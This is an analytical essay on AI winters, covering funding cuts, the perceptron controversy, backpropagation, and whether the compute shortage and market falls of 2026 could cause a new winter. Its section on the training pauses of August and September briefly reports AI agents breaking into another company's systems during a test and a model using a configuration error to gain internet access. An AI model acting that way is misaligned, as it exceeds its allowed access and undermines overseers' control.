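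A 1996 textbook treated artificial life, a label that covered all of this work, as one of AI's three main approaches, alongside symbolic AI and neural networks. Artificial life soon faded as a separate field, though parts of it survived elsewhere. Its decline isn't much of an objection to Haigh, because a field open to many ideas will try some that fail.

A better objection is that language research became less varied. Church had wanted to make room for a different kind of work, but by the time he wrote his history he thought his side had been too successful and there was "no longer much room for anything else". Textbooks were leaving out the arguments of Pierce and other critics, and he worried that students would learn the popular methods but not their limits.

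Shared evaluation probably contributed to this narrowing. One person interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* said that "the climb started" after researchers began reporting scores on the Penn Treebank, a large collection of parsed sentences released in 1993. Another said that DARPA had once favored crazy ideas that just might work, but that its attitude under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, was "show me the metrics."

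*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises a similar argument about AI as a whole by the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson. If researchers can publish in the best places only by beating the top score, their safest choice is to improve a method that already works. Koch and Peterson point out that several approaches, including Bayesian networks, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. They partly blame tests that suited deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with more data and computing power.

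The two parts of the optimistic view are therefore in tension. Common tests made research more empirical, but over time they rewarded researchers for doing much the same thing. The variety that Haigh admires flourished before one method could outperform the others on most of these tests.

### Did researchers promise less?

Some researchers became more cautious. By 1990 McCarthy was far vaguer about dates than Simon had been in 1960, though DARPA's Lupo was already promising great things from neural networks in 1988. These are a few well-known people whom others have chosen to quote. Finding out whether the typical researcher became more cautious would require comparing dated forecasts from a broad group before, during and after the winter.

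The work people chose to do may be a better guide than their predictions. Church's group went for what he calls low-hanging fruit, such as labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or something else. They wanted to concentrate on what they could do, knowing it wouldn't solve the whole problem of language. He says about fifteen years of this work brought fairly stable results and funding.

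Whatever caution the winter taught did not last in public, and by the 2010s claims had grown bolder again. In 2011 IBM used the AI label for Watson, a system that beat human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, though the company hadn't thought of its early speech research as AI. A sceptical article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking lists more recent predictions about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can). Elon Musk said in December 2025 that it could arrive in 2026, and according to the article, several other technology leaders expect it by about 2029. These leaders have far better systems to point to than Simon had, and some of them may be right.

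Regular testing doesn't necessarily restrain such claims. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, worry that chasing top scores could itself encourage talk of superhuman performance and lead to unrealistic expectations and another AI winter. A company can accurately report that its program makes fewer errors than people on a set of news broadcasts and still be wrong to say that it understands speech better than they do.

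## The view that the winters did lasting damage

The case for lasting damage concerns work that had no long-term backer like IBM, which had kept a speech group going since the 1970s. That support is part of the reason statistical language research could take off around 1990. A funder can cancel a grant in a single meeting, but a laboratory that has let its students and programmers go may need ten years to replace them, and by then few people may remember why the work once looked promising.

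People who hold this view can accept that many of the cancelled projects were poor. They object that cuts also end good projects, which don't restart by themselves when the money returns.

### Hendler's delayed effect

A cut can weaken a field years after it happens, as the computer scientist James Hendler argued in *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008). According to Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, Hendler thought three conditions combined to cause the winter of the 1980s:

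- The US government had cut its spending on AI research in the 1970s. The effect arrived five to ten years late, because projects that already had approval ran to their end.
- AI researchers had "disowned" expert systems, which worked in industry, and favoured topics where they had made less progress.
- The hardware for AI became much cheaper and easier to own, which upset the balance of power between research groups.

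The delay matters most for young researchers. Doctoral students and postdocs do academic research under professors' supervision, as *Computing Is Indeed a Discipline in Crisis* in Communications of the ACM points out, and grants often pay their salaries. One funder's cuts can also affect projects that others fund. In a Fortune report (2025) on recent American cuts, a professor named Cho explained that companies and foundations often pay universities' overheads at the same rate as the government, so a lower federal rate would reduce those payments too.

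A made-up example shows how long the delay could last. Suppose a government awards 30 AI grants a year, each lasting three years, so that 90 are running at any time. Each running grant lets a laboratory admit one doctoral student a year. A doctorate takes five years, and a graduate needs another seven to be ready to lead a group. In 1974 the government halves the number of new grants, and in 1980 it returns to 30 a year.

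| | First fall | Lowest years | Back to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grants | 1974 | 1974–1979 | 1980 |
| Running grants and new students | 1974 | 1976–1979 | 1982 |
| New doctorates | 1979 | 1981–1984 | 1987 |
| New group leaders | 1986 | 1988–1991 | 1994 |

The six-year cut reduces the number of doctoral students entering the field by 270, or three normal years' intake. New doctorates are scarcest from 1981 to 1984, after the government has restored the grants, and the shortage of new group leaders lasts into the 1990s.

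This timing fits the complaints at the 1984 panel, where speakers said DARPA had more money than good researchers to spend it on. It also suggests that the cuts of the 1970s may have contributed to the later winter by leaving too few trained people, which would help explain the underqualified company staff Chandrasekaran worried about.

But a boom can cause a shortage of staff even without earlier cuts. American interest in AI was growing quickly in the 1970s, as Haigh's membership figures show, so new people may have replaced some of those who lost their grants. Hendler quotes Lighthill's report to explain the American cuts, though it probably had little to do with them. To support his argument, he would need yearly counts of AI doctorates, which nobody seems to have published for this period. Even if he is right about the shortage, more doctorates wouldn't have made Lisp machines competitive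 with cheap workstations.

### Teams that broke up

The Stanford Research Institute had to abandon two lines of work in about a decade. In the early 1960s, Charles Rosen's group there built a neural-network machine called Minos. The money for it ran out in 1966, according to Olazaran's 1991 thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, which is based partly on interviews with the people involved. The group moved into symbolic AI and built a mobile robot, Shakey, but cuts to American robotics in the 1970s affected that project too.

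Rosen's colleagues were skilled enough to find other work, as Peter Hart did in expert systems. But a team knows things its members never write down, such as which parts of a robot tend to fail and why somebody added an odd line to a program. DEC's engineers needed about a year to learn to maintain XCON, with help from the university that had built it. A group trying to revive an abandoned robot from published papers would have found it harder.

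Researchers who lost government money could have moved to companies, but *Man and Machine* (2013) includes the claim that American corporate research began to disappear in the early 1970s, just as the Mansfield rule was making visionary researchers harder to support. IBM's speech group shows that this wasn't true everywhere. Other researchers moved abroad. Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI, says that eminent British researchers emigrated to the United States after Lighthill's report. Britain lost these researchers, but they stayed in the field.

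### What Minsky and Papert proved

Neural networks are the best test of the claim that the AI field dropped good ideas for bad reasons, because neural networks later became the basis of most modern AI.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. His Mark I machine had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights, and eight outputs. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. When it gives a wrong answer during training, a simple rule adjusts the weights.

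In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights have severe limits. The simplest example is that they cannot compute exclusive or (XOR). A hall light with a switch at each end follows XOR if it is on when exactly one switch is up. A perceptron that predicts whether the light is on needs a weight *a* for the first switch, a weight *b* for the second, and a threshold *t*.

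| First switch | Second switch | Light | What the perceptron needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *a* > *t* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *b* > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

The second and third rows together require *a* + *b* to be more than 2*t*. Since *t* can't be negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so *a* + *b* must be more than *t*. The last row requires the opposite, so no weights work, however long the training lasts.

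Minsky and Papert also proved more general results. For example, a perceptron can compute whether a picture has an odd number of black dots only if at least one of its units takes input from every dot. This defeats the purpose of dividing the work among many simple units.

An extra layer solves the light problem easily. One unit in the middle outputs 1 if at least one switch is up, and another outputs 1 if both are. The final unit subtracts the second output from the first. Researchers already knew in the 1960s that networks with more layers could solve such problems, but they had no good way to train them. If the final output was wrong, the training rule didn't specify which of the middle units to change.

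Minsky and Papert wrote little about these larger networks. They gave an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called testing that judgement an important research problem. Many readers took the book as proof that all neural networks were a dead end.

### How the field shrank

Most of the damage to neural-network research came before Minsky and Papert's book. Olazaran finds that the field was already in crisis by 1965 or 1966. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had run into trouble with its networks and was using a training method from them to improve antennas and telephone systems. Widrow later said that Minsky and Papert's results were "pretty much irrelevant" because his group had been working with much more sophisticated models. But by 1969 he did not want to return to neural networks, and Rosen's group had moved on to robots.

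Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons. He wanted to build one that could see, hear and speak, called Tobermory after a talking cat in a short story by Saki. If a mouse ran across the room, Tobermory was supposed to identify it aloud from its colour, tail and squeak. Rosenblatt never got enough money for a project that large, and he died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday. His colleague David Block had reviewed *Perceptrons* in 1970 and complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the finished structure.

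Minsky exaggerated when he claimed in 1981 that after the book "ten years went without another significant paper on the subject." Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and James Anderson in the United States worked on networks that could recall a whole pattern from part of it. Stephen Grossberg studied networks that learn without anyone giving them the right answers. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, in Japan, proposed a layered network for recognising images. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the origin of the networks that later transformed computer vision.

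Much of this work took place outside the United States and was closer to psychology and brain science than to AI. Toosi and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that the ALPAC and Lighthill reports mostly targeted neural networks. ALPAC was about translation, and Lighthill was kinder to computer models of the brain than to robots. Olazaran cites Lighthill's report as evidence that such research was strong in Britain.

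### Money or rivalry?

Rosenblatt's main sponsor was the Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, an official there, told Olazaran that it could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt failed to get that much from ARPA or the National Science Foundation, and Denicoff was sure this happened well before *Perceptrons* came out.

At a memorial event in 1971, Rosenblatt's Cornell colleague Richard O'Brien gave a different account, saying that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, when the money "melted like summer snow". The amendment may have made Rosenblatt's last year or two harder, but Congress passed it in November 1969, too late to explain the crisis of the mid-1960s. Growth in American science funding had already slowed in about 1965.

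The rivalry was partly about money. Minsky and Papert said one reason they wrote the book was to stop funding and effort from going into misguided practical uses of neural networks. Researchers in symbolic AI also had better access to computers, because ARPA had equipped their laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert.

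Olazaran argues that the book's proofs did not force anyone to give up on networks with several layers. In his view, symbolic AI won because it had ARPA's support and was closely tied to the digital computer, which was improving quickly. He later argued in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that the story that the book had settled the matter came from symbolic AI researchers' need to justify their position and their share of the resources.

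He is right about the proofs, but he gives too little weight to the training problem. Widrow and Rosen had good reasons to want neural networks to succeed, but neither group had found an efficient way to train several layers. That difficulty explains why progress stalled, and the rivalry helps explain why so few people got money to keep trying.

The dates also make neural networks a weaker example of what AI winters do. The field collapsed in the mid-1960s, while ARPA was spending generously on AI, so a general slowdown was hardly the cause. The field suffered because one agency had most of the money and preferred another method. That could happen just as easily in a boom, though researchers have fewer other funders to turn to in a winter.

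### The return in 1986

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an article in *Nature* on backpropagation, a method for training neural networks. The method uses units whose outputs vary smoothly instead of jumping between 0 and 1, so the program can calculate how a small change to any weight would affect the final error.

Suppose raising one weight by a tiny amount raises a middle unit's output by 0.2 times that amount, and any rise in the middle unit's output raises the final output by half as much. Raising the weight then raises the final output by 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, times the change in the weight. If the final output was too high, the program lowers the weight slightly. It does this calculation for every weight, working backwards from the output, and then repeats it with more examples.

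Backpropagation was one of several reasons for the revival. Expert systems had done little for speech or vision, and engineers had begun building computers with many processors working at once, which suited neural networks. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had also pointed out in 1982 that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, yet people can do complex things in a few hundred milliseconds. The brain must therefore do these things in fewer than a hundred steps in a row, while AI programs of the time needed millions.

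It is hard to know how much sooner this could have happened. Paul Werbos worked out the basic calculation in his 1974 Harvard thesis, but it attracted little attention. A larger and better-funded group of researchers might well have noticed it. XOR needs only a tiny network, so researchers could have used a 1970s computer to show that the method worked.

The neglect of neural networks probably delayed the ideas by several years, but delayed practical uses by less. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless in the 1960s because the electronics weren't ready. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar list several other things that later helped, including better starting weights and large collections of data. Neural networks also remained a minority interest until the 2010s, long after backpropagation had made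 them respectable.

### Projects nobody proposed

Funders can also discourage work without rejecting it. Toosi and colleagues write that DARPA funded AI freely in the 1960s but later began to ask for specific timelines and clear deliverables.

Suppose a researcher can propose one of two projects. The first has a 90% chance of producing a result worth $1 million within two years. The second has a 10% chance of producing one worth $30 million, but it takes eight years. On average, the first is worth $0.9 million and the second $3 million. But if the sponsor reviews every project after two years, the second will have no results yet, even if it would eventually succeed, so a sensible researcher proposes the first. The sponsor never sees the better idea, and historians won't find a rejected proposal for it in the sponsor's records.

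Denicoff's memories of Rosenblatt suggest something like this happened. He described Rosenblatt's work as traditional science and said it attracted less money because it didn't promise a large practical benefit.

Demands for results can also encourage hype. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec thought his colleagues had promised DARPA too much in their first proposals and then felt unable to promise less in the next. *Man and Machine* adds that many AI researchers later used other names for their work, such as "informatics", partly because the new names helped them get funding.

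Denicoff also gave the best defence of impatient sponsors. He believed any funding programme makes 80 or 90% of its progress in the first few years, and he had often heard researchers say they needed only one more year and another million dollars. Some of them must have been right, but an official who funded them all would have had no money left for new fields.

### Did people really leave?

Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, found no sign that established AI professors left in large numbers after the 1980s boom. This is evidence against the claim that AI lost its leaders, but not against Hendler's argument, which applies mainly to students.

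Lighthill thought his report had done Edinburgh good. In a November 1982 letter that Agar found among Lighthill's papers, he told John Kingman, who chaired the SRC's successor, that the changes after the report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". He suggested that Kingman ask the university's principal, who he said would confirm that the main AI work had gone well while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He also blamed the earlier departures of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins on difficulties at Edinburgh, not on his report.

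Edinburgh did good work in those years, including its version of Prolog, and there had been real quarrels. But Lighthill was defending his own judgement, and a month earlier Needham and Swinnerton-Dyer had called for an upgrade there. The department had four academic staff in 1979, so it was flourishing only by a modest standard.

Lighthill also complained in 1982 about people who wanted AI to "dabble in the neurosciences" at the expense of British industry. The people who revived neural networks four years later had crossed that boundary. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Hinton had trained in psychology and, at Edinburgh, in AI.

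### Whose memories survive

Most first-hand accounts of the winters come from people who stayed in AI. Alan Bundy arrived at Edinburgh in 1971 as a young researcher and was still there when he gave a talk on his memories of the period, *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In Singularity Weblog's *AI is So Hot, We’ve Forgotten All About the AI Winter*, Nils Nilsson recalls that researchers "weren’t disheartened at all" and kept working. He may be right about the researchers he knew, but a student who left AI in 1975 to write banking software might remember the period differently, and interviewers had no reason to look for her.

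This makes the losses look smaller than they were. Survivors can also exaggerate the losses, especially if their side won in the end. After 1986, neural-network researchers could tell a flattering story about a good idea that powerful rivals had suppressed. Papert (1988) complained that this history cast him in a fairy tale, and that its romantic appeal added to the excitement about neural networks. He admitted that he wasn't a neutral observer either.

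Rosenblatt left no such account. By the time Olazaran tried to find out why Rosenblatt's funding had run out, both Rosenblatt and Block had died. The people he could ask included Yovits and Denicoff, former officials of the agency that had declined to fund a larger perceptron.

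## Whether a hardware shortage would lower expectations

When a sponsor declines to pay for a machine, nobody finds out whether it would have worked, so its supporters and critics can both keep their opinions. A hardware shortage would leave many projects untested in the same way.

### What a missed target shows

When a laboratory misses a target, other people have to guess whether the method is bad or something else went wrong. The miss should count against the method only to the extent that a miss is more likely with a bad method than with a good one.

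A hypothetical investor thinks there is a 60% chance that a new training method is promising. The developers say they will reach a certain test score by the end of the year, but they miss it. The chance of a miss was 20% if the method is promising and 80% if it isn't.

Of 100 projects like this one, 60 would have promising methods, and 12 of those would miss. Of the 40 without promising methods, 32 would miss. Projects with promising methods would therefore account for 12 of the 44 misses, so after a miss, the investor's belief that the method is promising should fall from 60% to 12/44, or about 27%.

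Now suppose that chips are so scarce that hardly anyone can finish training on time. Projects with promising methods miss the deadline 90% of the time, and the others miss it 95% of the time. Of the 100 projects, 54 with promising methods miss it, as do 38 of the others. After seeing a project miss its deadline, the investor's belief that its method is promising is 54/92, or about 59%, close to the 60% it started at.

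The same numbers affect people with different starting opinions like this:

| Belief before the miss | After an ordinary miss | After a miss during the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 79% |
| 60% | 27% | 59% |
| 20% | 6% | 19% |

Three ordinary misses in a row would lower the belief of the enthusiast in the top row to 6%, while three misses during the shortage would lower it only to 77%. About 26 misses during the shortage would lower anyone's belief as much as one ordinary miss does. The number could be higher, because this estimate treats each miss as separate evidence, and one chip shortage might explain them all.

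If the developers reached their target despite the shortage, the investor's belief would still rise from 60% to 75%. In ordinary times, the same success would raise it to 86%.

### Hype that nobody can test

Hype can survive a hardware shortage because nobody is able to check it. A developer can claim that its next model would do a scientist's job if it had ten times as many chips, and can keep claiming this, perhaps correctly, for as long as nobody has them. Companies that bought expert systems in 1985, by contrast, found out within a few years how much the systems cost to maintain, which hurt the people selling them.

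Developers could make their claims easier to check by stating how much compute they need. If a laboratory predicts a score for a training run of a certain size, gets the chips for that run and still misses, the shortage doesn't explain the miss, and the investor should go back to the first set of numbers. People can also still judge the products they already use during a shortage. If an AI service keeps giving a law firm false references, its lawyers will lose faith in it even if the supplier is short of chips.

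The example also assumes that people know about the shortage and accept it as the reason for the miss. They may blame AI instead, as Chandrasekaran expected customers in the 1980s to do when unqualified staff caused failures. Someone whose chatbot stops working every afternoon because the company running it is short of chips could easily decide that chatbots are unreliable.

Developers are tempted to blame a chip shortage for every setback. In 1983, DARPA's planners believed that AI mostly needed better computers.

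### The shortage of 2023

The closest precedent is the chip shortage that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies rushed to order accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once, and Nvidia, their main designer, couldn't get enough made. The worst bottleneck was packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. In September 2023 Mark Liu, chairman of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, said the company could meet only about 80% of its customers' needs and that the problem should ease in about a year and a half. That November OpenAI stopped accepting new paid subscribers to ChatGPT for about a month because it couldn't keep up with demand.

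Expectations rose anyway. Nvidia's data-centre sales grew from $15 billion in one financial year to $47.5 billion in the next. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey.

This gives some support to the view that a shortage wouldn't cause a winter, but it was an easy test because nobody had to stay optimistic through several years without better models. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a far better model than its predecessor, in March 2023, so people could see progress while they waited for chips. Judging by Nvidia's sales, the supply of chips was also growing very fast, though not as fast as demand.

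### Memory and power in 2026

By 2026 the main constraints were memory chips and electricity. AI data centres used so much memory that its price rose sharply for other buyers. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reports that Intel forecast a prolonged slowdown in personal computer sales, partly because of memory prices.

A shortage of power and higher borrowing costs also made data centres slower and more expensive to build, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that UBS analysts estimated pauses in construction could put about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk.

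Demand kept growing through all this. The best figures come from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which published its accounts in October before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic wrote that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute." A company about to sell shares would rather report a shortage of chips than a lack of demand, but it would be hard to increase revenue that much without plenty of customers.

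A shortage can even make a company's accounts look better for a while. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute costs didn't jump when demand did. Its revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

The shortage also makes bad news harder to interpret. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, the last figure from press reports. Revenue grew by 147% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. Growth may have slowed because demand for Anthropic's products is close to its limit, or because the company ran out of capacity to sell, in which case the slower quarter is weak evidence about demand. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026)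 writes that growth will probably pick up again in the fourth quarter. If it does so just as new chips arrive, lack of capacity will look like the better explanation.

### The training pauses of August and September

Over the same months, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training by choice. OpenAI acted after its agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into another company's systems during a test in July. It also had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be capable of serious cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the better attempts. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI,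 2026) gives its restart date as 28 August.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to announce a pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and had resumed most of this training by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

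OpenAI gave rapid progress in its own research as one reason for being more careful, and disappointment played no part in these pauses. An outsider who heard this would have had more reason to think the models were powerful, and perhaps less reason to think the companies could control them.

These pauses, though, were too short and too limited to show that expectations can survive a long shortage. A company that buys capacity more than a year ahead has little need to change its plans for a two-week interruption. OpenAI also continued smaller training runs, and *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that neither company paused completely. Customers saw new products arriving as usual, as Anthropic had just released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI was about to release Astra. Everyone expected training to restart soon, so a student choosing a subject or a bank considering a loan had little reason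 to reconsider.

Investors did react when a longer and wider slowdown seemed possible. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow AI development, and other leaders agreed. AI and chip shares then fell around the world, which suggests that some investors had bought them expecting fast progress. But chip shares recovered within about a week, Investing News Network reports, so this episode also provides little evidence about the effects of a long shortage.

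### How a shortage could become a winter

AI companies and their lenders have committed large sums on the assumption that AI will keep improving and that customers will keep paying more for it. By Tom's Hardware's count, Anthropic has signed compute contracts worth roughly $800 billion. The five with the largest stated values would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Understanding AI estimates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending. But its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

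Suppose a shortage lasts five years, and new models are barely better than old ones because nobody can train much larger ones. Customers who would have paid more for a better model keep the one they have. Cheaper competitors catch up because the leaders' models are hardly improving. Revenue levels off, lenders decide the old forecasts were wrong, and builders can't borrow for the next data centre. Funding falls sharply and stays low, and the public loses interest in a technology that looks much the same. That would be an AI winter, even though it began with a lack of chips and the existing systems still worked.

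A delay can hurt a company financially even if its customers are still waiting. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 8% interest for a data centre that will earn $2.5 billion a year after running costs. If the centre opens at once, the company can repay the loan in almost exactly five years. If the centre waits two years for a connection to the power grid, the company will owe $11.7 billion when it opens. After five years of planned earnings, the company will still owe about $2.5 billion, and many of its chips will be old.

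Utkarsh Ahuja, founder of the investment firm Moon Pursuit Capital, made the same point to Investing News Network. He said higher borrowing costs and slower approvals can reduce returns "even when demand meets expectations."

Anthropic's contracts protect it from some of this risk. One supplier, Nscale, can bill only for capacity it delivers, and Anthropic can cancel any part of its Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. But Anthropic owes Amazon and Google minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. It is therefore better protected against a lack of chips than a lack of customers, and a long chip shortage might drive customers away.

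Chip prices would help show when a shortage had turned into an AI winter. During a supply-driven pause, buyers compete for chips and prices stay high. If funders gave up on AI, demand would fall and hardware would soon be plentiful and cheap, much as it was when the Lisp machine market collapsed. More available hardware would not by itself revive research.

Predictions vary about how bad a financial collapse would be. The investor Ruchir Sharma, quoted in The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026), expects the damage to be "severe but not permanent", with AI still advancing as the speculation fades. The economist Paul Krugman thinks that a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession and that the recovery would be painfully slow. Both could be right, because the technology could keep improving while investors who had lost money refused to pay for new data centres.

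### The market falls of autumn 2026

AI shares fell repeatedly that autumn. Associated Press' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reported that they were falling again on 4 December. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was down 1.2% during the day, it reported, even though most US shares were rising. EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026) reported that investors were asking whether AI companies could earn enough to pay for their infrastructure.

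The earlier falls had a mixture of causes:

| Date | What fell | Investors' worries | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 October | Alphabet by 13%, Intel by 29% | Slower growth in search advertising, weak computer sales | Lang and Uberti |
| 5 November | Nasdaq-100, an index of mostly technology companies, by about 6% during the day | New limits on building data centres after the US elections, financing, returns on spending | The Korea Times |
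| Week to 20 November | Nasdaq-100, briefly to more than 20% below its peak | Cost of the build-out, debt, turmoil over Nvidia's leadership | Investing News Network |

These worries were mainly about profit and, to a lesser extent, supply. Few investors seem to have decided that the technology didn't work. Ted Parkhill, who runs an investment firm, told The Korea Times that AI would certainly transform the world in the long run, but that "the market's moving from the promise of AI to the price of AI." Krugman doubts that the companies building data centres will capture enough of the benefits to repay their costs. Alphabet's fall had something to do with AI working, because people using AI answers in Google's search engine was one reason its advertising grew more slowly.

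Supply and profit are hard to separate. A rule that delays a data centre restricts supply, and it also frightens investors because it delays their returns. In this way, a shortage could discourage the people who fund AI without changing anyone's opinion of the models.

Lenders have been more consistently nervous than shareholders. CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out computing power, issued bonds in April that were trading at about 72 cents on the dollar by late November, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can't Seem to Find Its Footing*. John Belton of Gabelli Funds said in the same article that investors now expected the largest companies' spending to peak in 2027 and decline in 2028.

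Even so, one autumn of falling share prices is not an AI winter. Shares rebounded strongly in late November before slipping again, and forecasts for 2027 differ widely. NDTV Profit's *S&P 500 Muted As Nvidia's Huang Triggers Rotation Out Of Tech* reports that JPMorgan's strategists were optimistic about US shares, while Bank of America's had the lowest S&P 500 forecast of any major Wall Street firm. A decline in spending that began in 2028 and lasted for years would be much more serious than a few weeks of share price movements.

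### What ends each kind of slowdown

| | Capability-driven winter | Supply-driven pause | Developers' decision to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can end it | A method that works, and funders willing to believe in it | More chips and power, or ways to do the same work with less | Safeguards the developers trust, or fear of falling behind |
| Can anyone predict when? | Hardly | Roughly, because builders know how long a factory or power line takes | Only the developers, if they have set a clear condition |
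| Do rivals still want the prize? | Mostly not | Yes, as long as they can pay | Yes |

Funders will tolerate a delay more easily if they know roughly how long it will last. Nobody can predict when a capability-driven winter will end, because that depends on someone finding a better method. In 2023, by contrast, the head of TSMC could give a rough date for the end of the chip-packaging shortage, and waiting times for Nvidia's chips shortened in 2024. Electricity supply may be less predictable than packaging, though, since it depends partly on local politics.

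The government race of the 1980s faded once Japan's project no longer looked like a threat. In a hardware shortage, however, rivals can still believe in AI's value and compete harder for the hardware they need. Lu Zhang, who runs the investment firm Fusion Fund, told Investing News Network that compute is now so important that big technology companies can't risk letting a competitor control it, so "they have to invest, regardless."

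By Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic has told investors that it plans to automate its own AI research and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Governments still act as if the hardware matters. In 2026, the United States began requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. Chinese laboratories have kept competing despite American export controls.

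The same rivalry makes a voluntary pause hard to prolong, because a company under pressure can end its own pause but not a chip shortage. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but withdrew that promise in February 2026. Anthropic now distinguishes slowing down inside one company, which it says it has done, from slowing the whole field, which would need governments and competitors to agree on verifiable rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that how long such efforts last depends partly on market pressure.

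Suppose that winning the race is worth $100 billion to the company in the first example if the new method is promising and nothing if it isn't, and that spending another $10 billion would raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If the company thinks the method has a 60% chance of being promising, the expected gain is $12 billion, which is more than the extra spending. After an ordinary miss, that probability falls to 27% and the expected gain to about $5.5 billion, so the company should stop. After a miss during the shortage, the expected gain is still about $11.7 billion, so it should continue.

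But a shortage also makes chips more expensive. If the same $10 billion now bought only enough chips to raise the company's chance of winning by 15 points, the expected gain would be about $8.8 billion, which is less than the chips cost. The company should then stop spending, even though it believed in the method almost as much as before. It would have good reason to start again once chips became cheaper, provided it could still borrow the money.

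## What researchers would do if hardware stopped growing

A researcher who lost half her grant in 1990 could wait about two years and then buy as much computing as before with the remaining half. In a hardware shortage, waiting wouldn't help her even if she kept the whole grant.

### How much cheaper computing became

A common rule of thumb is that computing per dollar doubles every two years. At that rate, it would have doubled six times, growing 64-fold, between 1987, the usual start date for the second winter, and 1999, when attendance at AI conferences was at its lowest. A laboratory that lost three-quarters of its budget over that period could still have bought 16 times as much computing in 1999 as in 1987.

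Historical price data support the direction but differ on the size. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist Nordhaus, compares several inflation-adjusted price indexes. It gives the declines as continuously compounded rates, so a yearly decline of *r* multiplies computing per dollar by e<sup>12*r*</sup> over 12 years. The table applies each index's rate, mostly from the 1990s, to the whole period.

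| Index | Yearly fall in price | Computing per dollar in 1999, compared with 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| US government, computers and accessories | 17.8% | 8 times |
| US government, personal computers and workstations | 31.2% | 42 times |
| Doubling every two years | 34.7% | 64 times |
| Academic study of personal computers | 38.3% | 99 times |
| Nordhaus, cost of calculation | 57.5% | about 1,000 times |

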